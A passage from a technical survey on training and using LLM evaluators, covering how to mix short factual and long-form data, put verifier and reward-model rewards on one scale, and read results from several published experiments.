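With θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1, h₁ = 10, h₂ = 1 and equal shares, joint training gives 0.09. This is close to θ₁, the best value for the single answers, because the pairs hardly constrain this parameter. Merging with equal weights gives 0.5 whatever the curvatures. If the pairs were the main constraint on the parameter, joint training would give a value close to θ₂.

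The Prometheus 2 paper had reported the opposite, that merging beat joint training. Its comparisons came from a separate dataset, and Zangooei and colleagues argue that averaging two models then cancels some of their unrelated errors. When the pairs are built from the same examples, the errors are more alike, so fewer cancel. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by changing only the source of the pairs.

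The size of the gain is also uncertain. Joint training used nearly twice as many examples and, with the same number of passes through the data, nearly twice as many training steps. The researchers did not test whether the counterfactuals would help as much if they were added as ordinary single answers. They also trained each model only once. For correctness, the same question could appear in training with its right answer and in the test with its wrong one, or the reverse. A counterfactual written for the training question might then resemble the test answer, which would favour joint training.

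The trained judge also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three larger general models, by 11.8 points. But those models had only the instructions, while the trained judge had also seen hundreds of labelled examples. The training examples were at most 2,048 tokens long and the verdicts were only pass or fail, so the results do not show whether the method works for research reports or graded scores.

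### Choosing a protocol for each use

The choice of method depends on how the developer will use the verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which covers grading students' mathematics, points out that comparisons are central to collecting preferences, while grading against a rubric needs scores with a stable meaning. Landesberg writes that overall agreement with the labels can be enough for comparing whole systems, but not for choosing among answers to one prompt. Computing needs matter most in training, where the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers per prompt, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

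| Use | Protocol to try first | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a short factual answer | a pass/fail verdict with the reference answer | correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted |
| Grade an essay or report | a score for each quality, with a rubric or an example of known quality | whether the grades are as strict as the experts' |
| Collect preference pairs | a comparison in both orders | ties and verdicts that change with the order |
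| Pick the best of two to four answers | direct selection or comparisons | recovery on answers of similar quality |
| Pick the best of many answers | a scalar reward model or weighted scores | ties for first place and correlation within each prompt |
| Reward a model during training | a scalar reward model or weighted scores | ties among answers to the same prompt, and cost |
| Compare two systems over many prompts | comparisons in both orders, or average scores | whether the judge favours one system's length or style |

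## Mixing long-form and short factual data when training an evaluator

Developers who need one evaluator for both dates and research reports can train it on examples of both. Public training data rarely contains the right mix, so they have to plan it. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Find or create training pairs for every cell that matters in use.
2. Label short answers by correctness. For long answers, use experts, a rubric, or pairs built so that one answer should be better.
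3. Set the share of each cell in training instead of accepting the shares in the available data.
4. Keep at least one whole answer format out of training, and test the evaluator on it.
5. Save several versions of the evaluator during training (*checkpoints*) and keep the one whose weakest cell is strongest.

### Finding and labelling the pairs

Labels for short factual answers are easy to produce. A developer can have a model answer the same question several times, check the answers against the reference, and pair a correct one with a wrong one, as Singh and colleagues did for mathematics.

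Long answers are much more expensive to label than short ones. In the medical part of LongJudgeBench, expert labels cost about 640 yuan per pair. At that price, 27,000 training pairs would cost over 17 million yuan. It therefore makes sense to keep expert labels for testing and create training labels in other ways.

*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to label 33,000 pairs of answers with a rubric. The answers were based on web pages, restaurant data or news articles, and the two answers to each prompt came from models chosen at random from a set of 12. For each pair, o3 compared the answers for invented content, completeness and wordiness, and for citations if they were based on web pages. It then gave an overall verdict, with more weight on the first two criteria. The researchers ran every comparison three times and kept the majority verdict. On a sample of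 300 pairs, o3 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81% of the time, so an evaluator that learned to reproduce its labels perfectly would still disagree with people on about one pair in five.

A developer can also build pairs in which one answer ought to be better. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, did this in three steps:

1. A language model reads a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a scientific paper, and writes a question that the document can answer.
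2. A model answers the question with the document in its prompt. This becomes the chosen answer.
3. The same model answers the question without the document. This becomes the rejected answer.

The method produced 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs on general knowledge, science and medicine. The training answers average 582 tokens (about 440 words), longer than most training data but far shorter than a research report. The labels depend on the assumption that seeing the document makes an answer better. This is plausible for obscure facts, but the model may be able to answer a broad question well without the document, and seeing it may lead to a narrower answer.

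Training an evaluator on pairs of short answers and pairs of long answers doesn't teach it to compare a short answer with a long one, because no label shows whether a correct one-sentence answer should beat a page-long answer with errors. The training set also needs some examples that pair a short answer with a long one, balanced so that the longer answer does not usually win. The prompts should make clear what kind of answer the user wants, because the right verdict depends on it.

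### Setting the shares

Available datasets vary widely in size. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) started from a pool in which the smallest dataset had about 500 examples and the largest 700,000. If a developer simply combines them, the largest datasets determine most of what the evaluator learns. Cao and colleagues sorted the judging data into categories, then used fewer examples from the large categories and repeated examples from the small ones.

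A common formula for this sets the share of cell i to

p_i = n_i^α / (sum of n_j^α over all cells)

where n_i is the number of pairs in the cell and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the shares are those of the available data. With α = 0, all cells have the same share.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 short pairs, the size of the training set for the judge JudgeLRM, and 27,000 long ones, the size of Hu and colleagues' training set. Answers in the JudgeLRM set average 118 tokens. The table assumes training on a total of 127,000 pairs, including repeats.

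| α | Long share of pairs | Long share of answer tokens | Uses of each long pair | Uses of each short pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 57% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 72% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 83% | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Even without any adjustment, the long pairs make up 57% of the answer tokens. Whether this affects what the evaluator learns depends on the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss has one term per pair, regardless of answer length, so the long pairs have a weight of 21%. A generative judge usually learns only from the verdicts it should write, so the answers in its prompt do not count in the loss either. The 57% would matter if the developer also trained the judge to predict the answer text.

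The length of the verdicts can matter too. If the judge writes 100 tokens of explanation for a short pair and 400 for a long one, and the loss is an average over all tokens, the long pairs get 52% of the total weight. The developer can avoid this by first averaging the loss within each verdict.

Difficulty also affects how much each group of pairs influences training. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. If this probability averages 0.1 for short pairs and 0.3 for long ones, the long pairs contribute 45% of the total slope despite being only 21% of the pairs. As the evaluator improves on one group, the other gains influence even if the data mix stays the same.

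The token share always affects how much compute training takes, and long answers may not fit within the token limit. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. both set a limit of 4,096 tokens. A 10,000-token research report would exceed it, so a developer who adds such reports to the training data has to raise the limit or train the evaluator on reports with their endings cut off.

A lower α also has a drawback. At α = 0, training repeats each long pair more than twice on average and leaves out over a third of the short pairs. With so few long pairs repeated, the evaluator may learn their particular topics and phrases instead of how to judge long answers.

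### How much should be long?

No published experiment seems to vary the share of long answers in an evaluator's training data while keeping everything else the same. For now, a developer has to try several shares and compare the results for each cell.

In the closest experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on mixtures of examples with explanations and pairs with only a verdict, rather than on mixtures of long-form and short factual data. They tested it on RewardBench and on their own benchmark, JudgerBench, part of which requires explanations and particular output formats.

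| Share of verdict-only pairs | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 82.3% | 66.5% |
| 66% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| 75% | 83.3% | 61.2% |
| 83% | 83.4% | 43.8% |

Adding verdict-only pairs improved both the RewardBench and JudgerBench scores until those pairs made up 66% of the mixture. Beyond that, the RewardBench score still rose slightly, but the JudgerBench score fell sharply. A developer who watched only RewardBench would have chosen the worst mixture in the table. A developer who keeps adding short pairs and tests only on short answers could make the same mistake with length. However, the 66% threshold can't be used to set the share of long answers, because the length of an answer is different from whether the verdict includes an explanation.

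*UNCLE* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) also found that training a policy on more data of one kind does not reliably improve its results on that kind of task, but experiments with policies do not show how mixing long-form and short factual data affects an evaluator.

Another option is to calculate the weights instead of choosing them. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each training pair its own weight in the loss. They start with equal weights, train a reward model for some steps, and then calculate how a slightly higher weight for each pair would have changed the loss on a small, carefully labelled *target set*. Pairs whose higher weight would have lowered this loss get more weight, the others get less, and the process repeats. In one version, a formula calculates the weight from the pair's content, so it can also weight pairs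 collected later.

The researchers tested the method on about 156,000 preferences from users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, with a target set of 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding. On separate test pairs from the same fields, the weights lowered the loss by 15%, to 0.578, so it must have been about 0.68 without them. That is close to the 0.69 loss of a model that gives both answers a probability of one half, so the unweighted model was a weak starting point for this task.

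The experiment dealt with subject matter and used a small model with 0.5 billion parameters, so its results may not carry over to answer length. A developer could try the method with a target set of dates, explanations and reports, but minimising the average loss on this set could still leave the model performing poorly on a small or difficult cell. Driss and colleagues point out that the target can be any differentiable function of the model, so a developer could give the weakest cell extra weight.

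### Holding out formats and choosing a checkpoint

To test how an evaluator handles a format it has never seen, a developer can leave all the pairs of one format, such as lists, out of the training data and test on those. A random split can't test this, because every format then appears in both the training and the test data. Repeating the test with each format in turn shows which ones the evaluator can judge well without training on them.

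A low score on the held-out format may only mean that the format is hard to judge. It helps to compare it with the scores of an untrained evaluator and of one whose training included the format:

share of the gain = (accuracy without the format − untrained accuracy) / (accuracy with the format − untrained accuracy)

If a judge scores 60% on lists before training, 72% after training on the other formats, and 80% after training that includes lists, then the other formats provide 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gain. All the training runs should use the same number of pairs. Otherwise the comparison would also measure the effect of more data.

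For the same reason, the developer should hold out whole sources and construction methods. A list in the test set may be a new format for the evaluator, but if the same model wrote it under the same instructions as the training answers, it may share other features that the evaluator learned from them.

Choosing the checkpoint requires a set of pairs separate from both the training and the test data. Driss and colleagues use 100 pairs only to decide when to stop training. That is too few for a developer who wants to compare several cells. At 70% accuracy, 100 pairs in a cell give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the cell with the lowest score may be lowest only by chance. With 400 pairs in a cell, the standard error is 2.3 points.

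The weakest cell is not necessarily the one with the lowest accuracy, since cells differ in what guessing would score and in how far the experts agree. A developer can adjust for both:

adjusted score = (accuracy − guessing) / (attainable accuracy − guessing)

Suppose that an evaluator choosing between two answers is right 66% of the time on reports and 70% on explained answers. If disagreement among experts limits the attainable accuracy to about 70% on reports and 90% on explained answers, the evaluator has achieved 0.8 of the possible improvement over chance (50%) on reports, but only 0.5 on explained answers. It therefore has more room to improve on explained answers. These limits are only estimates, so the developer should check whether slightly different values would change which format to prioritise.

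### Training on long pairs and searching for evidence

Hu and colleagues used their 27,000 pairs to train OpenReward, a generative judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical articles before deciding which of two answers is better. During reinforcement learning, the judge received one point for a correct verdict, plus half a point for choosing suitable search tools if the verdict was also correct. It largely stopped searching without this bonus, and searched too much when the bonus did not depend on a correct verdict.

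The table gives accuracy on the test pairs, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 58.3% |
| JudgeLRM | 50.8% | 50.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| RM-R1 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1, trained further on the long pairs | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
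| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| OpenReward | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

Most existing evaluators average close to 50%, but the large general models do much better on Wikipedia questions, and their low averages come from science and medicine. DeepSeek-V3.1 is right on only 33% of the 1,000 medical pairs, more than ten standard errors below chance, so it clearly tended to prefer the answer written without the document. It may have overrated confident but unsupported answers. Some of the rejected answers may also have been better, but checking that would require human labels.

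RM-R1, a generative judge that reasons before giving its verdict, provides the clearest evidence that the training pairs help. Further training on them raised its average from 54.2% to 68.0%, with gains in all three subjects. The model had no search tools before or after this training, so search cannot explain the improvement.

But the test pairs come from the same procedure as the training pairs, so RM-R1 may have learned to recognise answers written with a document rather than to recognise better answers. An example in the paper's appendix, about a method for classifying French literary texts, shows how this could happen. One answer begins with a statement that the provided information does not cover the topic. The other names the competition that set the task. An evaluator could choose correctly by rejecting answers with such statements or preferring those with specific names, without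 understanding the method.

OpenReward scores another 23 points higher than the retrained RM-R1. Search probably accounts for much of this gap, since it raised GPT-4o's average by nearly nine points without any training. But the two judges also differed in their earlier training and in how they were trained on these pairs, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the tools.

An evaluator that can search may still not base its verdict on the evidence it finds. In one published example, two answers describe foreign influences on Romanian culture. RM-R1 chooses the one with a numbered list because of its structure. OpenReward searches Wikipedia and chooses the other, which is the answer labelled better in the dataset. Yet OpenReward mostly justifies its choice by saying that the answer is more detailed, and it hardly uses the search results.

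### Do long pairs also teach an evaluator to judge short answers?

Hu and colleagues also tested OpenReward on two existing benchmarks with different kinds of questions and mostly shorter answers.

| Evaluator | Training examples | RewardBench | PandaLM's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | 27,000 | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| RM-R1 | 72,000 | 68.3% | 72.7% |
| JudgeLRM | 100,000 | 74.5% | 72.4% |
| Prometheus 2 | 200,000 | 71.6% | 72.8% |
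| RRM | 420,000 | 78.5% | 77.7% |

OpenReward was trained on relatively long answers and does well on short ones, whereas JudgeLRM was trained on short answers and does no better than guessing on the long pairs. These results could suggest that evaluators generalise more easily from long answers to short ones than the other way round. If so, developers could train an evaluator mainly on long answers, and it would need little extra training to judge short ones.

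The evidence for this is weak. The long test requires specialist knowledge, and OpenReward can look up facts while JudgeLRM cannot. OpenReward was also trained on pairs built in the same way as the test pairs. JudgeLRM might have failed on the same questions even if the answers had been short. GPT-4o can process 600 tokens without difficulty, but it averaged only 54% without search.

OpenReward's result on RewardBench may also have little to do with its training. Cao and colleagues report a score of 78.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Chat without any training as a judge, and Hu and colleagues appear to have built OpenReward from this model. The two papers may have used different prompts, so the scores are only roughly comparable. If OpenReward simply kept an ability it already had, that would suggest developers can add long pairs without doing much harm to a model's judgement of short answers. It would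 not show that learning to judge long answers teaches a model to judge short ones.

Hu and colleagues found that the training data of RM-R1 and JudgeLRM overlaps substantially with RewardBench, while OpenReward's hardly does. The RewardBench scores of RM-R1 and JudgeLRM may therefore be too high, which would understate how well OpenReward compares with them.

Comparing RM-R1's RewardBench scores before and after its further training would be a fairer test of transfer, since the same model would be tested without tools both times. It would be better still to train one evaluator on long answers and another on short ones, then test each on both lengths, especially if the questions were the same.

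### Training on four different lengths

Huang, He and colleagues ran part of such an experiment. They created 30,000 preference pairs with the procedure they used for Long-form RewardBench, except that they obtained the prompts by *back-translation*, in which a model reads an existing text and writes an instruction that the text would answer well. They divided the pairs into four groups by answer length, trained scalar reward models and generative judges on each group, and tested them all on Long-form RewardBench.

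The scalar models did about equally well whichever group they were trained on. The generative judges tended to be more accurate when their training answers were longer, and judges based on Qwen did much better than those based on Llama. Huang, He and colleagues show the results only in a graph.

These findings are consistent with their test with inserted errors, in which a scalar model also handled length better than GPT-4o. They suggest that developers should train a generative judge on some answers as long as those it will judge, while a scalar model may not need them. If labelled long answers are scarce, they are probably better used to train the generative judge.

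However, developers cannot use this experiment to decide how to mix long and short answers, because each model was trained on only one length group and tested only on long answers. A judge trained on the longest group might have become worse at judging short answers, and the test would not have detected it. If the researchers also removed training answers of fewer than 200 tokens, as they did for the benchmark, even the shortest group contained no short factual answers, such as dates. The scalar models' stability would then apply only to generalising from medium to long answers, not from short factual answers to reports.

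The prompts probably also differed between the groups, and a judge may have benefited from prompts more like those in the benchmark. Ruling this out would have required short and long answers to the same prompts.

### Learning from ratings instead of pairs

An evaluator trained on preference pairs may not score short answers and reports on the same scale. Training on ratings can avoid this if the ratings mean the same thing in every dataset.

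PrefBERT, an evaluator with only 150 million parameters, learns from ratings of 1 to 5. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained it on 19,000 examples from two datasets. One contains mostly long answers, each over 150 tokens, with ratings of their quality. The other contains medium to long answers with ratings of their correctness. PrefBERT reads a reference answer and the answer to be judged, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its loss is the squared distance to the rating s, rescaled as

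target = (s − 1) / 4

so that a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. The two datasets use the same numbers, but a 4 for quality and a 4 for correctness are not necessarily equally good answers. A developer who mixes ratings should have some answers rated under both standards and check whether the scales match.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer open-ended questions, using PrefBERT as the reward. They compared PrefBERT with a general scalar reward model, GRM-Llama-3B, and with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference. GPT-4 rated all the test answers, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

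| Reward used in training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the models trained with GRM-Llama-3B and PrefBERT about equally, but people much preferred the one trained with PrefBERT, whose answers were far shorter. The human ratings contain an error, because that model's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its ratings of 3.5 to 3.6 on each of the three question sets. PrefBERT ranks first among the rewards with either figure.

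In one example from the paper, the prompt is a request for 66 words in support of a petition to save a television series. People rated a 688-word response 1 and a 58-word response 4. GRM-Llama-3B scored the long response higher, by 0.37 to 0.22, while PrefBERT scored the short one higher, by 0.82 to 0.45.

These results do not show that mixing the datasets made PrefBERT better, because PrefBERT also receives a reference answer, while GRM-Llama-3B receives only the prompt and the answer. The reference gives some indication of the right length and content, which could explain much of the difference. Measuring the effect of mixing would require training PrefBERT on each dataset alone and on both together, with the same number of examples each time. The reference answers for the test questions averaged 185 words, so the experiment does not cover short factual answers or reports.

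### One mixed evaluator or several specialists

A developer can also train a separate evaluator for each kind of answer. The main argument for doing so is that the standards for one kind do not interfere with those for another. A mixed evaluator can use what different kinds of answers have in common, and the developer has only one model to run and maintain.

The OpenGenAlign experiments directly compare training on separate and mixed datasets, though they don't isolate answer length. Zhang and colleagues first tested eight existing scalar reward models on 1,500 of their own pairs. The best scored 78.1%, despite having the lowest RewardBench score of the eight. They then trained three reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one on 50,000 general pairs about chat, safety and reasoning, one on their own 33,000 pairs, and one on both.

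| Training pairs | RewardBench | OpenGenAlign's test |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 general | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| 33,000 from OpenGenAlign | – | 85.9% |
| both | 86.1% | 86.0% |

The mixed model did as well as the specialist on the specialist's own task. It also scored slightly higher in all four RewardBench categories. The 0.7-point gain on RewardBench could be due to chance, but the 12-point gain on the other test could not. About 40% of the pairs in the mixture came from OpenGenAlign, and the researchers did not test other proportions.

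This is encouraging for developers who want a single evaluator, but the "long" in OpenGenAlign refers mainly to the source material that the answering models had to read. Some of the answers are only a few sentences long, so the experiment mixes tasks more than answer lengths. The standards for these tasks also conflict less than those for dates and reports, since an invented statement is a fault in every OpenGenAlign task.

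The specialist also helped on a task outside its training data. Zhang and colleagues had language models answer questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages. Compared with generating a single answer, having the specialist pick the best of four answers from a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score from 28.5 to 39.3 on HotpotQA and from 8.7 to 15.0 on MuSiQue. The reference answers in these datasets are usually only a few words long, so this is some evidence of transfer to short factual answers. But the researchers compared this method only with single answers and with further training of the policy, not with selection by a general reward model, which might have picked equally good answers.

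Specialists make most sense when the evaluators need different inputs. A verifier for short factual answers needs a reference, and a judge of reports may need a rubric or search results. A specialist can still cover a wide range of sources. Su and colleagues trained a verifier on exam questions and used it, without further training, as the reward on two other datasets, one with answers by web users and one with answers by language models. With one training algorithm, the policies reached accuracies of 49.3% and 44.0%, compared with 33.1% and 28.1% when the reward was exact match. The verifier's task stayed the same, since all of these answers could be checked against a reference.

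With several specialists, something has to decide which of them judges each answer. If this choice is right with probability r, and a specialist has accuracy s on its own kind of answer and u on the other kind, the overall accuracy is

r × s + (1 − r) × u

Specialists are therefore better than a mixed evaluator with accuracy m only if r is greater than (m − u) / (s − u). If specialists score 90% on their own kind of data and 60% on the other, and a mixed evaluator scores 86%, the right specialist has to be chosen more than about 87% of the time. In the OpenGenAlign experiment, the specialist had no advantage over the mixed model, so even choosing the right specialist every time would not have improved accuracy.

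A developer usually knows which prompts have a short reference answer and can send those to a verifier and the rest to a judge. Choosing between them is harder when users can ask anything, because the same question may call for a date or a full explanation. A mixed evaluator avoids that choice, but the developer has to test it again on every answer length and format after any change to its training data, whereas retraining one specialist doesn't change the others.

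## Using evaluators to train one model on both short and long answers

A developer training one model to answer both quiz questions and requests for reports has to decide how to reward each kind of answer. One design uses a single evaluator, usually a scalar reward model, for every prompt. The other uses a verifier for prompts that have a reference answer. For the rest, it uses a reward model or a claim checker, which tests the statements in an answer one at a time.

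With the second design, the developer has to combine rewards from evaluators that may use very different numbers.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

A verifier typically returns 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores can span tens of points. The difference between an answer's reward and the reward expected for that prompt, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training makes the answer more or less likely. If a correct date has an advantage of 0.75 and a good report has one of 9, the reports largely determine what the model learns, even if only half of the prompts ask for them.

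The simplest remedy is to divide the reward model's scores by a constant. Yin and colleagues divided them by 20 in the runs that also used a verifier. The GRPO algorithm offers another remedy. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm normalises the rewards within that group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows the advantage of the best of four answers in some invented cases.

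| Rewards for the four answers | Unscaled | Reward model's scores divided by 20 | Normalised within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz question, verifier: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Quiz question, verifier: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report, reward model: 22, 10, 10, 10 | 9 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Report, reward model: 10.4, 10, 10, 10 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 1.5 |

Dividing scores by a constant preserves the difference between a clear winner and a near tie. Normalising them within the group removes that difference, so a lead of 0.4 points has the same effect as a lead of 12. With normalisation, the developer doesn't have to choose a constant, but training may respond strongly to tiny, meaningless score differences between reports.

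Normalisation also doesn't guarantee that both kinds of prompt have equal influence. When all answers to a quiz question get the same verdict, the model learns nothing from them. This hardly ever happens with reports, because a reward model rarely gives all the answers exactly the same score. Suppose half of the prompts are quiz questions, and the verifier gives all answers the same verdict on 60% of them. Reports then make up 71% of the prompts that affect training.

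A constant should reflect how much scores vary between answers to the same prompt, rather than across the whole dataset. If a reward model's scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 4, dividing by 20 reduces it to 0.2. The verifier's standard deviation is 0.5 when the policy is right half the time, so the reports would have too little influence. Dividing by 8 would make the two standard deviations equal. But once the policy is right 90% of the time, the verifier's standard deviation falls to 0.3, and the constant would need to be about 13.

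### One reward model or a separate verifier

Yin and colleagues compared the two designs by varying the prompts and the rewards separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The mathematics prompts were competition problems, and the chat prompts were varied user requests. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard.

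| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half chat, reward model for both | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Half chat, verifier for mathematics | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
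| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

When one reward model scored all the answers, replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts hardly changed the MATH500 score and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost 20 points. Using a verifier for the mathematics half instead raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.5 points.

The gain on MATH500 could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the run with one reward model using a different random seed, it scored 80.6%, almost as high as the run with the verifier. The repeated run scored 52.5% on AlpacaEval, so the loss there looks more substantial, although they report only one run with the verifier.

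The scale of the rewards may explain part of the AlpacaEval loss. Yin and colleagues compare the two mixtures to isolate the effect of the reward on the mathematics half. But they divided the chat scores by 20 only in the run with the verifier, and this scaling also changed how much the chat prompts counted relative to the mathematics prompts. Repeating the run with several divisors would show whether the verifier itself lowers chat quality.

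Training in two stages avoids the problem because each stage uses only one kind of reward. Training first with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2% on MATH500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval. The reverse order gave 80.4% and 52.2%. But these runs had twice as much training as the mixtures, so they do not show that two stages are more efficient.

The policy trained only on chat did nearly as well on MATH500 as the one trained with the verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may recognise correct reasoning. The result could differ for factual questions, because more careful reasoning does not supply a date that the model never learned.

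### Are the better chat scores just a matter of length?

The reward model made chat answers longer mainly when the training prompts were open-ended. The median AlpacaEval answer had 668 tokens before training, about 440 after training with the verifier, and 400 after training on mathematics with the reward model. It had 665 after mixed training with one reward model and 729 after training on chat alone. On MATH500, the median stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run.

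Length and formatting do not explain the whole difference in chat quality. On Arena-Hard's *style-controlled* score, which corrects for both length and markdown, the policy trained on chat gets 77.0% and the one trained on mathematics with the verifier gets 62.8%. This gap of 14.2 points is nearly as large as the uncorrected gap of 15.2 points.

But these scores come from another evaluator, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which may share some of the reward model's preferences. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the chat policy's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the mathematics policy's fell from 29.9% to 8.9%. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 13. They tested only three policies with Gemini, none trained on a mixture of prompts, so the comparison between the two mixed designs relies on Qwen2-72B-Instruct alone.

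The experiment also covers a limited range of lengths. The mathematics answers include several hundred tokens of working, and no answer in training could exceed 3,072 tokens. The results therefore do not show how to train one model to give both answers that are just a date and reports of 10,000 tokens.

### Rewarding open-ended answers against a reference

A reward model is not the only way to score the open-ended half. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used a reference answer for each open-ended prompt. A language model extracted key points from the reference and a few keywords for each point. During training, a program scored each answer by how well its keywords matched those of the reference:

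score for a key point = longest shared sequence of keywords / larger of the two keyword counts

If the reference contains the keywords "concession", "digging" and "opening" in that order, an answer with the same keyword sequence scores 3/3, while one that repeats the sequence three times scores only 3/9. The final reward averages this content score with a style score from small programs that check features such as length and formatting.

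Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics, open-ended prompts or both. The table gives the averages over six mathematics tests and five open-ended benchmarks.

| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics, verifier | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 open-ended, reference-based reward | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 of each, verifier and reference-based reward | 51.9 | 30.7 |
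| 5,000 of each, verifier and reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |

Training on the mixture with the reference-based reward did as well on mathematics as training on mathematics alone, and scored only 0.4 points lower on open-ended tasks than training on those alone. Training on the mixture with the reward model was 1.5 points worse on mathematics and 2.5 points worse on open-ended tasks. Different reward scales are unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers used GRPO, which normalises rewards within each group.

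With the reference-based reward, answers became longer at first, then shorter, and then stabilised, while training with the reward model continued to favour longer answers.

The choice of matching rule strongly affects the results. When Jiang and colleagues gave credit only for the share of keywords in an answer, the open-ended average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, because the policy wrote very long answers to include as many keywords as possible. Even the better rule does not check whether the sentences around the keywords are true. It can also penalise a good answer that approaches the subject differently from the reference, which is a particular risk for research reports.

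### Separate rewards for short and long factual questions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, built a system closer to the case of dates and reports. Their short questions came from TriviaQA and mathematics datasets, and a quarter of the mathematics problems had no solution. For long answers, they wrote questions about web documents of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. They also made TriviaQA questions open-ended, for instance by turning a question about who won the 2008 men's final at Wimbledon into a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname.

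A rule assigned these rewards to short answers:

- 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly;
- 0.1 if the model declines to answer;
- 0 if the answer is wrong;
- −0.2 if the rule cannot extract an answer.

Declining pays better than guessing only if the model's chance of being right is below 10%.

For long answers, the language model GPT-OSS-120B checked each claim against the source material, which the policy could not see when answering the rewritten TriviaQA questions. The reward was

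reward = C − 0.2F − 0.2D

C is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the answer has faults such as garbled or repetitive text and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 0 for one rich in detail.

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. On SimpleQA, its share of wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its accuracy also fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Most of the drop in wrong answers on SimpleQA therefore came from the model declining to answer.

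Long answers became more accurate but contained fewer claims. The next table shows Qwen3-4B's results on questions about a supplied document (Facts Grounding) and on two tests that supply no document. The last two columns show the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were right and the share that were wrong, respectively.

| Test | Answers without a false claim | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
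|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding, before | 47.1% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Facts Grounding, after | 79.4% | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| LongFact, before | 38.0% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact, after | 73.0% | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| FactScore, before | 5.0% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| FactScore, after | 44.2% | 6.1 | 1.9 |

On Facts Grounding, training removed about three true claims for each false one. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the answer is for. A doctor may prefer the shorter answer, but someone who wants an overview loses almost half of the correct information. GPT-OSS-120B also checked the answers in this test, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search checked the answers in the other two.

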